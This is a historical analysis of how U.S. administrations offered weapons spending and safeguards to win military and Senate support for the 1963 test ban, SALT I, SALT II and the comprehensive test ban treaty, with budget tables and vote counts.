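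Kennedy wrote that he was only restating what his officials had already told the Senate's committees, which was largely true of the safeguards. But the letter gave senators a short public commitment from the president himself, which they could cite to constituents or to each other. The U.S. Senate's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* shows that William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, cited the letter during the floor debate to answer a question about whether the treaty restricted the use of nuclear weapons in war. The letter's assurance on this point required no military spending. The Senate approved the treaty on September 24.

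### The first budgets

Nobody knew before the vote what the safeguards would cost. Defense Department officials told reporters $100 million a year, according to the Press' *Testing by U.S* (1963). McNamara told senators that about $200 million already in the budget request for testing could also pay for standby facilities, with possible additions later. Hosmer calculated that the government would need $1 billion for equipment and buildings, plus $250 million a year. His list included a second underground test site, a complete missile range and twelve aircraft for collecting air samples. The estimates could differ this much because the promises were general. Hosmer complained that the administration should have worked out the details before it negotiated the treaty.

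The AEC sent Congress its first request on October 16, three weeks after the vote. The table's AEC figures come from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's hearing, and its Defense Department figures come from the State Department's *Table Comparing FY 1964 Effort and Proposed Program for FY 1965*. Fiscal 1964 ran from July 1963 to June 1964.

| Safeguard | AEC, fiscal 1964 | Defense Department, fiscal 1964 |
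|---|---|---|
| Underground testing | $130.6 million, up from $88.0 million in the earlier budget | $9.5 million |
| Laboratories | $17.9 million for new buildings, to be spent over four years | $45.9 million |
| Readiness | $73.2 million, up from $6.0 million | $88.0 million |
| Detection and intelligence | A supporting role | $101.1 million |

The Defense Department's share came to $244.5 million, and it proposed $277.4 million for the following year. These are planned figures, and Congress may have provided different amounts. In November the House Appropriations Committee cut part of the AEC's overall request, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Public Works Appropriations, 1964* (1963).

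The totals also include work that the government would have done anyway, so they overstate how much the safeguards added. The AEC's spending on tests and readiness rose $109.8 million above its earlier budget for the same year. Savings elsewhere in the weapons program reduced the net increase to $94.6 million, or about 14 percent of what the AEC had planned to spend on weapons. The AEC did not ask for a larger appropriation to cover this. It used money left over from the previous year and savings in other programs, mainly from smaller uranium deliveries.

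Most of the increase went to readiness. The AEC expected to spend $121 million over 20 months on aircraft, rockets, instruments and construction in the Pacific, and then $20 million to $25 million a year to maintain it all. It had started some of this work before the treaty, to prepare for another series of atmospheric tests, and it told Congress that the long-range preparations for a series were the same as those for staying ready to resume testing. Without a treaty, the government would presumably have bought much of the same equipment and then used it. Most of the readiness money probably still counts as an addition, because the baseline here is a treaty without the promises, which would have left little reason to keep preparing.

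The case is weaker for underground testing. The AEC's revised budget returned spending to about the previous year's level, so the promise seems to have reversed a planned decline rather than started a buildup. Spending was still higher than planned, but a year-to-year comparison would not show the increase.

The new laboratory buildings are the clearest addition, although they were the smallest item. The AEC or the White House's Bureau of the Budget had cut several of them from the year's original plans. One was a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, for protecting workers from radiation and other hazards, which its director said had been a concern since the 1950s. Others were a craft shop and a cafeteria extension at the Livermore laboratory in California. When Hosmer asked why the Los Alamos project had suddenly become urgent, Major General Austin Betts of the AEC said the country had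 decided to show laboratory staff that weapons work still mattered. Hosmer suggested that the purpose was partly to give scientists "eyeball evidence", and Betts agreed. The Bureau of the Budget refused one request, a $4.75 million biomedical laboratory at Livermore, because its main purpose had too little to do with the safeguards.

These figures don't show how much the safeguards added to the Defense Department's spending, because they come without an earlier plan for comparison. The detection money included the Air Force's personnel and operating costs, and officials had already described proposals for better detection to the Preparedness Subcommittee in May, two months before the treaty existed. Part of the readiness money was for an existing missile research program.

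It was also unclear who would make sure that the government kept its promises. The AEC and the Defense Department shared responsibility for the safeguards, and Hosmer told the October hearing that he did not know of anyone in overall charge. The Joint Chiefs took on part of the task. According to a Department of Defense history, they were still sending the secretary of defense regular reports on the safeguards in 1977.

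### Did the safeguards buy support?

The AEC's figures show an increment, so the case passes the fourth test from the first section. It also passes the first test, because the Joint Chiefs could have endangered the treaty, and they asked for continued testing and readiness in July, before the administration had promised either. The administration then promised both, which satisfies the second test, although Kennedy agreed so early and readily that he may not have seen the promise as a concession. He had his own reasons to want a hedge against Soviet withdrawal, and the treaty already allowed the underground tests.

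It is less clear whether the promises changed the Chiefs' position. Burr and Montford write that the Chiefs approved the treaty as long as the White House met their conditions, and the closing sentence of the August statement supports this reading. The best evidence against it is how the Chiefs' reasoning changed between July and August. In July, their main objections were that the treaty might leave the Soviets with an important lead and that cheating might be worthwhile. More underground testing could not give the United States the high-yield weapons that the Soviets had already tested. In August, the Chiefs added a criterion that let political advantages make up for military disadvantages, and they found the political advantages sufficient. This was a natural way for them to change their position, since they had said in July that only nonmilitary considerations could justify the treaty.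 LeMay's testimony suggests that the harm of rejecting a treaty the United States had already signed also influenced them.

The Chiefs' remark that continued testing was not a criterion for the treaty matters less. The treaty's terms could not oblige the United States to run a test program, so it made sense to list the program separately. Later in the same statement, the Chiefs wrote that if the country ratified the treaty, it "must" test vigorously underground.

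The two explanations are also compatible. The Chiefs expected the safeguards to reduce the treaty's military disadvantages and the political gains to outweigh those that remained. They might have refused their support if either had been missing, but we can't know, because the administration never sought their endorsement without the safeguards. Most likely, the political case persuaded the Chiefs and the safeguards kept their support. This would still make it a compensation deal, but the safeguards would not have been enough on their own.

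There is less evidence that the promises won votes in the Senate. The Congressional Research Service holds that they helped win over Dirksen and, through him, the Senate. Dirksen's timing is consistent with that, because he announced his support for the treaty on the day Kennedy agreed to write the letter. But he did so before the letter was written, and he said it would help with other senators. He may have wanted political cover for a decision he had already made.

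Stennis and Richard Russell, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, received the most detailed promises in August, but both still opposed the treaty. It needed 66 of the 99 votes cast and got 80, so 15 supporters would have had to switch to defeat it. The safeguards could have prevented a shift that large only by securing the support of the Chiefs, whose opposition might have moved many senators at once.

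## SALT I and the weapons programs tied to it

Nine years after the test ban, the Joint Chiefs again attached a list of demands to their support for an agreement with Moscow. In May 1972, President Nixon signed the two SALT I agreements, a treaty on missile defenses and a five-year freeze on long-range missile launchers. The Chiefs backed them on condition that the government speed up work on new weapons. Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird went further and told reporters he could not support the agreements unless Congress paid for a new missile submarine and other weapons. Nixon wanted most of the same programs, but privately he refused to make the agreements depend on them.

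Most of the programs were already under way. The new work that Laird proposed after the signing would have cost about $168 million in its first year, much less than the government saved by cutting back its missile defenses. The Pentagon's demands probably did more to protect existing programs than to start new ones, since Congress might have cut the existing programs once an arms agreement made them look unnecessary.

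### What the agreements limited and left open

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two missile-defense sites, one around its capital and one at a field of ICBM silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. It banned defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. It had no end date, but either country could withdraw on six months' notice. The United States was then building the Safeguard missile-defense system, for which the Pentagon had planned twelve sites. The treaty allowed the United States to keep the site at Grand Forks, North Dakota, which was 90 percent complete, and build another around Washington.

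The Interim Agreement barred both countries from starting to build new ICBM launchers after July 1, 1972, and capped their missile submarines, according to *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1969–1972* (Poole 2013), the Chiefs' official history.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, built or under construction | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| SLBM launchers allowed without retiring older missiles | 656 | 740 |
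| Maximum SLBM launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Maximum modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

A country had to retire one older missile for each new one to go from the second row to the third. The Soviet Union could therefore keep about 2,360 launchers and the United States 1,710, not counting some old Soviet missiles on diesel submarines.

The agreement limited launchers. It did not limit bombers, MIRVs, or the modernization of existing weapons, according to a history by the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The United States was ahead in bombers and MIRVs, and Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Nixon on May 1 that its lead in both would be the argument for accepting fewer launchers. To preserve these advantages, the United States would have to keep spending on the weapons that the agreement allowed.

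### The fear of falling behind

Each country had about 1,040 ICBM launchers when the SALT talks began in November 1969, according to *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems* (Van Cleave, 1972), Senate testimony by a political scientist who had advised the US delegation. By May 1971 the Soviet Union reportedly had about 1,450 built or under construction, and the United States had stopped adding to its own.

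Laird warned in July 1971 that the Soviet programs "could mean the end of U.S. sufficiency and parity". On July 31 Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, the head of the Navy, stood in for Moorer and wrote to Laird on behalf of the Joint Chiefs. He said it now appeared that the talks would freeze the United States "in a position of serious strategic inferiority". *SALT's Rise and Fall* (2012), an essay by the analyst Michael Krepon on Arms Control Wonk, quotes both memos. By November the Chiefs thought the Soviet buildup had passed the point where a freeze would have been militarily sound.

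The United States had nothing new to deploy soon, and its main hope, the Undersea Long-range Missile System (ULMS), could not enter service before 1978. ULMS, later called Trident, was a new submarine and missile. At the end of October 1971, Laird urged Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, to include substantial money in the next budget for early deployment of new missile submarines. *Melvin Laird and the Foundation of the Post-Vietnam Military, 1969–1973* (Hunt 2015), the Pentagon's official history of Laird's tenure, quotes him as calling this perhaps "the best action we might take now" against the Soviet buildup.

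The choice of submarine also shaped the American negotiating position. If the United States quickly built more submarines of the existing type, it would want to leave SLBMs out of the agreement so that it could match the Soviet fleet. If it waited for ULMS, it would want SLBMs included, to limit the Soviet fleet while the new system was in development. The Pentagon preferred ULMS, so it wanted a freeze that covered submarines but allowed new ones to replace old ones.

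In a taped Oval Office talk before the summit, published in the Office of the Historian's *Conversation Among President Nixon, the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger said the agreement had to preserve the ULMS submarine, and Laird agreed. Nixon said he did not want to give the submarine away. He worried that critics would pick the agreement apart and accuse him of being outbargained.

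The Chiefs had already protected MIRVs in a similar way. In 1969 they accepted three of four negotiating packages, with some provisos, but flatly rejected the one that banned MIRV deployment. General Earle Wheeler, then their chairman, argued that even a temporary halt in testing would kill the Navy's program for a new submarine missile. Van Cleave, who disliked the results, complained in the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *International Negotiation* (1973) that the Americans had negotiated mostly among themselves, within the government and its delegation, and then presented the Soviets with a finished compromise.

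### The Chiefs' conditions

In April 1972 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed to Kissinger that the Soviet Union keep up to 950 SLBM launchers. When Nixon discussed the offer with his advisers on May 1, Moorer said the Chiefs would endorse it only if the government immediately accelerated the Trident program. On May 19 he told a group of hawkish legislators that the United States "could not live with this proposed agreement" unless Congress funded Trident and the B-1, a new long-range bomber.

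The Chiefs nearly withheld their support during the Moscow summit. The last dispute was over old Soviet submarines, some of which Brezhnev wanted to leave out of the count. On May 25 Moorer recommended a delay. General Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, told him that the Chiefs' opposition had caused Nixon and Kissinger "grievous distress". Moorer then telephoned the service chiefs and told them they could either say no or say that a compromise was better than no treaty. They agreed to say they would "acquiesce", provided that "we accelerate our on-going offensive programs as well as improvements to existing systems".

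Haig asked for a warmer endorsement. The Chiefs considered several other verbs and turned down "accept" because it implied they were free to reject their commander in chief's decision. Two and a half hours after their first statement, they told Haig that they were "in accord" with the president. They kept the condition about weapons, which, in Poole's account, Haig had not asked them to drop.

On June 2 the Chiefs sent Laird a fuller list. They asked for three assurances:

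1. A broad range of intelligence capabilities and operations to verify Soviet compliance.
2. Aggressive programs to improve and modernize US forces.
3. Vigorous research and development.

The Chiefs wanted these assurances in "a formalized national program" with a review every year. Like the safeguards of 1963, the assurances covered research and the detection of cheating. But the second assurance was much broader than any of the 1963 safeguards, since it could cover almost any strategic weapon that the agreements allowed. The annual review would have given the Chiefs a regular chance to complain if the money stopped.

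The Chiefs also wanted the government to maintain progress on Trident, the B-1 and a system for defending missile silos, and to speed up early work on a submarine-launched cruise missile, a small pilotless aircraft with a nuclear warhead. They asked for immediate steps toward missile defenses around Washington and for enough nuclear material to make new warheads. They opposed a comprehensive test ban, which was not part of SALT. Moorer repeated their position to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

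### Laird's threat and Nixon's reply

Laird made the bargain public on June 6, when he told reporters that he could not support the SALT agreements if Congress refused money for the new submarine and other offensive weapons. Krepon writes that Laird later told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "peace cannot be bought cheaply", and that Laird's and Moorer's support was "predicated upon" money for Trident, a new bomber and cruise missiles.

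The Chiefs had told the president what they needed in order to support him. Laird, a member of the president's cabinet, directed his threat at Congress, which would have to fund weapons programs to get the agreements. Many of the legislators who most wanted the agreements were also the most inclined to cut such programs. Laird was betting that they would vote for some weapons they disliked in order to get the agreements.

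Nixon thought it was a mistake to tie the B-1 and the new submarine to the agreements, although he favored both. He feared this would start "a hell of a fight among the Fulbright-types", meaning senators who supported the agreements and opposed more weapons. He was speaking in the Oval Office with Kissinger and Secretary of State William Rogers, who was about to testify and expected senators to ask whether the administration agreed with Laird. The exchange appears in the Office of the Historian's *Conversation Among President Nixon, Secretary of State Rogers, and the President’s Assistant*.

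Rogers warned that, on the other side, Henry Jackson might argue that the Senate should wait to see the defense budget before approving the treaty. Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington State, was liberal on domestic issues but wanted strong defense budgets. Nixon told Rogers that he needed ratification as fast as he could get it. Linking the treaty to defense spending could thus have given both camps a reason to hold the treaty back.

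Kissinger suggested that Rogers say the agreements and the weapons were each justified in their own right and that the administration strongly supported both. Nixon agreed. "Each should stand on their own feet," he said. A little later, after listing the weapons he favored, he added, "but I wouldn't link it." He considered Laird's statement "too belligerent, too threatening", though he said Laird had been talking to his own constituency.

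Nixon also explained why he thought the United States gave up so little in the agreements. Congress would not have paid for another missile-defense system, he said, and nobody would have given him a $20 billion increase in the defense budget to catch up with the Soviets. The agreements therefore ruled out only things the United States was not going to do anyway. The administration gave a different impression in public. Van Cleave told the Senate that Nixon had suggested the country would spend an extra $15 billion a year without the agreements.

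The link remained despite the new wording. On July 25, about seven weeks after Laird spoke to reporters, Van Cleave told senators that Laird and the Chiefs still insisted that the agreements were acceptable only with vigorous research, modernized forces and money for the B-1 and ULMS. Nixon could have ordered Laird to stop, but a public quarrel with his defense secretary might have reduced support for the treaty more than the link did.

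### The missile-defense site around Washington

Nixon and Kissinger regretted the Pentagon's demand for the right to defend Washington more than any other. The Chiefs wanted a missile-defense site there because it would give the president time to react. "We do not intend to shoot first," Moorer told the National Security Council in March 1972. Congress had shown little interest in the site. In August 1970 the Senate approved further work on the Safeguard missile-defense system but excluded Washington.

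In January 1972 Laird wrote to Nixon that defending Washington was "politically feasible" as part of an arms agreement that also cut back the rest of the missile-defense system. In March the American position still let each country defend either its capital and one missile field or two missile fields. In April Laird advised Nixon to drop the second option because he thought this would make an agreement more likely. Nixon did so, giving up the right to keep a second site at Malmstrom, Montana, where construction had started.

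In the June conversation Kissinger called this the "one major mistake" of the negotiation. He said Laird had guaranteed in writing that Congress would pay for the Washington site, and that the United States could have kept Malmstrom if it had held out. Rogers doubted the site could get through Congress. Kissinger told Nixon that he had been in no position to overrule Laird, the Joint Chiefs and his other advisers, but he also said, "We should have just told the military to go to hell."

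Kissinger's account is not quite fair to the Chiefs. Moorer wrote in his diary that they had wanted three sites: Grand Forks, Malmstrom and Washington. They recommended Washington and Grand Forks only when the administration made them choose between that pair and two missile fields. Moorer thought the Soviets could overwhelm any of these defenses, but he still preferred defending Washington and one missile field to defending two missile fields. General Royal Allison, the Chiefs' representative in the talks, warned before the summit that the United States might end up with Grand Forks alone while the Soviets defended both Moscow and a missile field.

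Nixon told Kissinger and Rogers that he had never felt the United States ought to build the Washington site, but he decided that the administration should ask for it, partly because he thought that failing to build it would send Moscow the wrong signal. When Rogers said that Congress would probably refuse, Nixon replied that he was "not too worried". If he meant that he could accept a refusal, he could satisfy the Pentagon easily by supporting the site in public and leaving Congress to turn it down. Congress eventually did so, but by then the United States had already given up Malmstrom in the treaty in exchange for the right to build the Washington site.

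### What was already in the budget

In December 1971, Nixon settled the size of the defense request for fiscal 1973 (July 1972 to June 1973). He asked for about $82 billion in budget authority, the permission to commit money, and $78.6 billion in spending during the year. While preparing the request, Kissinger and the budget director, George Shultz, cut several programs but added $400 million for missile submarines and Marine Corps readiness.

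On December 14 Laird asked for roughly another $1 billion, arguing that the lower total would leave no room for an accelerated ULMS, which he considered essential for the arms talks. Nixon refused. Laird had thus used the talks to argue for the submarine almost six months before he used the finished agreements to do the same.

| Program | Before the agreements | What the Pentagon sought in June 1972 |
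|---|---|---|
| Trident (ULMS) | In development; Laird had sought more money since October 1971 | Continued momentum and faster progress |
| B-1 bomber | In development | Continued momentum |
| Strategic cruise missile | Designers were studying the idea | A development program |
| Washington missile-defense site | Money for advance preparation but not construction | Immediate steps toward deployment |

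On the day Nixon signed the treaty, Laird ordered the Army to stop work at Malmstrom and to plan the Washington site as quickly as possible. Philip Odeen, an aide to Kissinger, estimated that the cuts to the Safeguard missile-defense system would save about $700 million in fiscal 1973 and that Laird's new work would cost about $168 million. The net saving was about $540 million. The new work was roughly 0.2 percent of the year's planned defense spending. Laird briefed congressional committees on these changes without asking the White House or sending them to the budget office. Hunt writes that Laird often did this on budget issues, to the White House's dismay.

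The first-year figure of $168 million understates what the Pentagon was asking for, because most of the money for a submarine or bomber comes years after the program starts. If the Chiefs' demands moved Trident forward even slightly, the sums in later budgets could have been far larger.

The cruise missile was the clearest new program. Huisken writes in *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (1980) that the United States normally debated strategic weapons at length before starting them, but the cruise missile appeared abruptly within a month of the signing. Laird wanted it, along with a faster Trident program, to show the Soviets that the United States would match their buildup. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, worried that Soviet air defenses might become able to shoot down ballistic warheads and wanted a weapon that flew in low. Huisken finds neither man's reasons well defined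 or convincing.

The timing suggests that the missile was compensation, since the Chiefs had asked on June 2 for faster work on it. But Huisken also finds clear evidence that officials wanted it as a bargaining chip. The Soviets had refused to discuss their own naval cruise missiles in SALT I, and American officials concluded that the Soviets would keep refusing until the United States had something similar to trade. The Chiefs might therefore have lost the missile in the next round of talks.

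### Jackson's amendment and the votes

Senators considered the weapons and the agreements at almost the same time. On July 25 John Stennis, now chairman of the Armed Services Committee, had to leave a SALT hearing to manage the military procurement bill on the Senate floor. The Senate turned to the treaty just after dealing with that bill. Whatever Nixon had said about linkage, senators who cared about the weapons knew how the bill had fared before they voted on the treaty, although Congress still had to appropriate the money.

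Edmund Muskie, a Democrat from Maine, called this order of business "ironic and bitterly disappointing" in the Congressional Record (1972). He argued that both countries had developed MIRVs and other offensive weapons partly to get through missile defenses, and that the treaty had just largely removed that reason. He complained that arms agreements had often "simply accelerated the arms race in areas not covered by the formal agreement". He voted for the treaty anyway. Laird's threat relied on senators like Muskie, who opposed the weapons but would not reject the treaty because of them.

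The Senate approved the treaty on August 3 by 88 votes to 2. The joint resolution on the Interim Agreement passed the House by 329 to 7 and the Senate by 88 to 2.

Jackson used the resolution to influence the next negotiation. He said he had serious misgivings about the unequal numbers in the Interim Agreement, and the Senate adopted his amendment by 56 to 35. The amendment stated that any future treaty should give the two countries equal numbers of weapons, and it became law with the rest of the resolution. It resembled the conditions that senators attach to treaties, though it concerned an agreement that did not yet exist. It included no money, but it gave Jackson a standard for judging any agreement Nixon or a later president reached with Moscow.

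Jackson also gained influence over the talks in another way. Nixon let him choose the Joint Chiefs' next representative in the negotiations, an unusual privilege for a senator, and he picked Lieutenant General Edward Rowny. Administration officials considered Jackson the key senator for the next agreement, which would be a treaty. In return for his support in 1972, he therefore mostly got a say in future terms. This cost the Treasury nothing, but it may have mattered more to him than another weapons program because it limited what the next negotiators could accept.

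### Whose deal was it?

The Pentagon made the demands, so SALT I passes the first of the four tests. The Joint Chiefs stated their condition before, during and after the summit. They could also have endangered the agreements by withholding their support, which Hunt considers critical for Senate approval. Nixon's "grievous distress" on May 25 suggests that he thought so too.

The president's own promise is harder to find. Nixon told Kissinger and Rogers that the administration should support the programs. Kissinger later said the administration had promised them to the Chiefs but would have gone ahead with them anyway. That is probably enough to pass the second test for the Chiefs. The public bargain was Laird's, in the sense that he demanded that Congress pay for the programs. Nixon disapproved of that demand but went along with a milder, private bargain.

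The promises are only one possible reason for the Chiefs' support. On May 25, Moorer asked his colleagues whether a compromise was better than no treaty, not whether the weapons were enough in return for the agreement. General William Westmoreland of the Army said that, put that way, they could live with a compromise. The agreements also gave the Chiefs much of what they had wanted from SALT, including a cap on Soviet ICBMs and SLBMs. General Allison thought the Interim Agreement was better than an unrestrained Soviet buildup.

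Kissinger had also considered a threat. By early March 1972 he had told Laird that "if Moorer can't line up the Chiefs, then maybe we shouldn't reappoint him". Moorer kept arguing with Kissinger that month, so the remark did not silence him, if he ever heard it. But his job depended on the president. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Nomination of Admiral Thomas H. Moorer, for Reappointment as Chairman* (1972) records hearings on June 22, 23 and 29, while the agreements were before the Senate. The third test is therefore uncertain. The promises gave the Chiefs a way to defend the agreements before Congress, but the Chiefs might have endorsed the agreements without any promises once Nixon had made his decision.

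There is even less evidence that Laird's demand won over senators. With 90 senators voting, 29 supporters would have had to change sides to defeat the treaty. Van Cleave, who opposed the agreements, told the Senate he could not imagine it rejecting them after the president had signed. Laird's demand may have helped the weapons more than the treaty. A senator who voted to cut Trident could now expect Laird to blame him for endangering the treaty.

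This possibility also complicates the fourth test. Compared with the December 1971 budget, the additions were small: the cruise missile, a renewed attempt to defend Washington and perhaps some acceleration of Trident. But Congress might have cut that budget. Nixon said that "the pull is all in the other direction", and the Safeguard missile-defense system had once survived in the Senate by a single vote. Muskie's speech gave colleagues grounds to use the treaty to justify further cuts. If enough senators would have agreed, the true baseline was lower than Nixon's request, and the Pentagon's main gain was keeping money it might otherwise have lost.

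## Later packages: SALT II, the comprehensive test ban and New START

The 1963 test ban and SALT I passed too easily to show much about whether promised spending can win approval for a treaty in trouble. SALT II, the comprehensive test ban and New START are better evidence because many senators opposed each of them. Presidents Carter, Clinton and Obama all offered spending on weapons or laboratories, and the Joint Chiefs endorsed all three treaties, but the Senate approved only New START.

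The size of the offer does not explain whether the Senate approved a treaty. It rejected the comprehensive test ban even though Clinton's program cost about $4.5 billion a year, and it approved New START after a last concession from Obama that averaged about $0.5 billion a year. Jon Kyl, the Republican senator who had done most to obtain the money, did not vote for New START.

### SALT II and the MX missile

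Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on June 18, 1979. It would have limited each country to 2,250 long-range missiles and bombers, including no more than 820 ICBMs with MIRVs, and allowed each to introduce one new type of ICBM. The Soviets would have had to scrap about 250 weapons, but they could have put more warheads on the rest. Kissinger, by then out of office, expected the number of Soviet ICBM warheads to double from about 3,000 to more than 6,000. He thought the Soviets would be able to destroy the American ICBMs in their silos by 1982.

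The main American answer was the MX, a large new ICBM that the Air Force would move among many shelters so that the Soviets could not tell which shelters to attack. According to the Chiefs' official history, Rearden and Foulks's *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1977-1980*, Carter came to office with doubts about the MX and thought military spending was much too high. But in early June 1979, less than two weeks before he signed SALT II, he approved full-scale development of the missile. In September he chose a plan for 200 missiles and 4,600 shelters.

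The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1979) had already asked for a commitment of this kind in a memo to Secretary of Defense Harold Brown. They wanted the president to declare that the treaty would not prevent the United States from deploying the MX in multiple shelters. They also wanted assurances about verification, cruise missiles and sharing weapons technology with NATO allies. The Chiefs asked Brown to forward the memo to Carter, but a White House aide wrote in June that Brown had apparently decided not to. The MX decision gave the Chiefs something they had asked for, though Carter may not have seen their request in writing. He also had a military reason to approve the missile, since the silos would have become vulnerable with or without a treaty.

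In their memo, the Chiefs also said they wanted the country to avoid "the mistakes of previous years, especially the post-SALT I period". Admiral Moorer, their chairman in 1972, said in the film *The United States and SALT* (1979) that he had supported SALT I because of Nixon's "firm commitment" to modernize US forces. According to Kissinger, by 1979 Carter had canceled, delayed or slowed the B-1, the MX, the Trident program and several cruise missiles. This gave the Chiefs a recent reason to doubt that one president's promise would bind the next.

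### The Chiefs, Kissinger and the price of SALT II

General David Jones, the new chairman, testified on July 11 that none of the Chiefs was "totally at ease" with every provision but that the risks were acceptable, according to The Michigan Daily's *Military chiefs not completely satisfied with treaty* (1979). The Chiefs called the treaty a "modest but useful" step. *SALT II and U.S. Strategic Safeguards*, a statement that appears to be theirs, attributes the danger less to the treaty's limits than to what the United States had failed to do for itself, so an endorsement on these grounds was also an argument for more weapons.

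The endorsement influenced at least one senator. John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat, adopted the Chiefs' "modest but useful" verdict and said he would vote for the treaty if his questions about verification were resolved, according to the press report *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate*. Senators Henry Jackson and William Cohen were less willing to rely on the Chiefs' testimony alone and asked to see the memos and cables between the Chiefs and the negotiators.

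Kissinger set the strictest terms. In testimony on July 31, printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The SALT II Treaty* (1979), he said he could support the treaty only with a larger defense program. He wanted the administration to submit the program, and Congress to authorize it and begin appropriating the money, before the Senate gave its consent, even if that meant waiting until the next session.

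Kissinger thought it was not enough to promise to go ahead with a weapon such as the MX after the vote. He also distrusted promises of percentage growth, because the baseline and the rate of inflation were open to argument. If prices rise two points faster than a budget assumes, a promised increase of 4 percent is really an increase of 2. His proposal would have largely solved the problem that senators vote on a treaty once but Congress funds a program every year, because senators would have seen the first money before they voted.

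But Kissinger also asked the Senate to warn Moscow that further support for proxy forces and armed movements abroad would endanger the arms talks, and to vote every two years on whether the Soviets had complied. No defense budget could meet this condition, because it depended on what the Soviets did.

When the hearings recessed in August, Time's *Kissinger’s testimony helps concentrate an emerging consensus* reported that the condition for approving the treaty was "almost certain to be a U.S. arms buildup". It attributed this message to Kissinger, the Chiefs, Brown and Senator Nunn, and judged that the treaty's chances had improved. Carter had planned to increase defense spending by 3 percent a year after inflation. In December he presented a five-year plan with faster growth, which Kreps and colleagues put at about 4 percent. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan later that month, and on January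 3, 1980, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate on the treaty, which it never took up again.

An extra percentage point of growth each year would make the annual budget about 5 percent larger after five years than under the earlier plan, and the five-year total about 3 percent larger. Carter might have ordered some of this increase anyway, because Iranian militants had seized the US embassy in Tehran in November and relations with Moscow were getting worse. The package clearly included a demand and a promise, but it is uncertain how much spending it added.

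The Chiefs testified for the treaty, as Carter needed them to. Nunn, who had demanded a larger defense budget, never had to vote on it. SALT II therefore shows that events can overtake a promise of military spending while senators are still deciding whether to accept it, but not whether Carter's promise would have been enough.

### A laboratory program in place of nuclear tests

The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992, and Congress imposed a moratorium the following month. On August 11, 1995, President Clinton announced that he would seek a treaty banning every nuclear explosion, however small. Clinton (1995), in *Remarks Announcing a Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*, said that six safeguards would define the conditions under which the United States would enter the treaty. According to the International Information Programs' *Fact Sheet*, published by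 the State Department, the government would:

1. Run a stockpile stewardship program, with a broad range of experiments, to keep high confidence in the safety and reliability of its nuclear weapons.
2. Maintain modern laboratories that attract and keep good scientists.
3. Keep the basic ability to resume nuclear tests if the treaty no longer bound the United States.
4. Continue research on better ways to monitor the treaty.
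5. Continue to develop its intelligence on nuclear weapons programs around the world.
6. Be prepared to withdraw and test if the secretaries of defense and energy could no longer certify a type of weapon that they considered critical.

The second, fourth and fifth of these closely resembled the Chiefs' safeguards of 1963. The first was very different. The Chiefs had put underground tests first, but the new treaty would ban them, so Clinton offered a scientific substitute.

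The stewardship program was supposed to predict, without exploding any weapons, how they would behave as they aged. Kitfield (2000) explains how it worked in *The Decline of the Nuclear Stockpile*. Each year the laboratories took apart a sample of weapons to look for signs of aging. They also studied the stages of a nuclear explosion separately. Giant X-ray machines photographed materials as they imploded, and a laser facility under construction at Livermore was meant to produce fusion on a tiny scale. The results would go into computer models, which scientists could check against records of more than 1,000 past tests.

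The program cost about $4.5 billion a year by 2000, including work on the $1.2 billion laser facility. It also depended on computers that did not exist yet. The laboratories wanted a machine 100 times faster than any then available, and a Livermore computing official who had worked on the Apollo moon program compared the task to making a basketball shot from half court.

The program secured the support of the people who would have to maintain the weapons. Clinton said in 1995 that the secretary of energy and the laboratory directors had assured him they could maintain the weapons without testing. C. Bruce Tarter, the director of Livermore, thought scientists' judgment could be kept reliable with the new facilities, but he later told Kitfield there was "not a chance in hell" of doing so without them. General Shelton testified in 1999 that the Joint Chiefs supported the treaty with the safeguards.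 Senator Biden said the six conditions had been critical to the executive branch's decision to seek a complete ban.

But most of the program predated 1995. Clinton had ordered it almost two years earlier, and Congress wrote it into law in a defense act for fiscal 1994. The government needed such a program as long as it did not test, with or without a treaty. The safeguards may have protected the program's budget and added the annual certification of the weapons. Without an earlier budget plan for comparison, there is no way to tell how much of the $4.5 billion was new money, but it was probably a small part.

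### Why senators accepted the safeguards and rejected the treaty

In October 1999 the Senate considered an amendment that would have made the six safeguards binding on future presidents. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and helped lead the opposition to the test ban treaty, said, "We do not have any problems with the safeguards." According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate adopted the amendment by unanimous consent. It then rejected the treaty 48 to 51, with one senator voting present, which left the treaty 19 votes short of the required two thirds. Only four Republicans voted for it.

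Opponents gave up nothing by accepting the safeguards. The amendment was part of the resolution approving the treaty, so it would take effect only if the treaty passed. Most senators wanted good laboratories and good intelligence anyway, and could fund both even if they voted against the treaty.

Opponents also doubted that the main safeguard would work. James Schlesinger, a former secretary of both defense and energy, argued that the laboratories were already losing confidence in the aging weapons. He expected the stewardship program to mature only around 2010 and said nobody could be sure how far confidence would have fallen by then. He wanted to keep the right to test, which more funding could not secure under a treaty that banned all tests.

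The sixth safeguard tried to meet this objection by promising that the United States would withdraw if it had to test. Pentagon officials had worried from the beginning that a future president would lack the political will to withdraw. The yearly certification required the laboratory directors and senior officers to report any problem, which was supposed to make it hard to ignore. But the president would still make the final decision, and he would have to leave a treaty that most of the world supported.

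Some opponents may have doubted that Congress would keep paying for the stewardship program. The House tried to cut $600 million from it for fiscal 2000, about 13 percent of its annual cost. The attempt alarmed the laboratory directors, who had warned that the program would fail without steady funding.

Victor Reis, one of the program's chief architects, told Kitfield that the treaty lost because the Senate and the administration never debated it and the safeguards as a single package. A longer debate might have helped some senators understand a complicated program, but it would have had to change 19 votes, and six former secretaries of defense had publicly opposed the treaty. Reis's role in designing the program also gave him reason to think that more people would have supported the treaty if they had understood it better.

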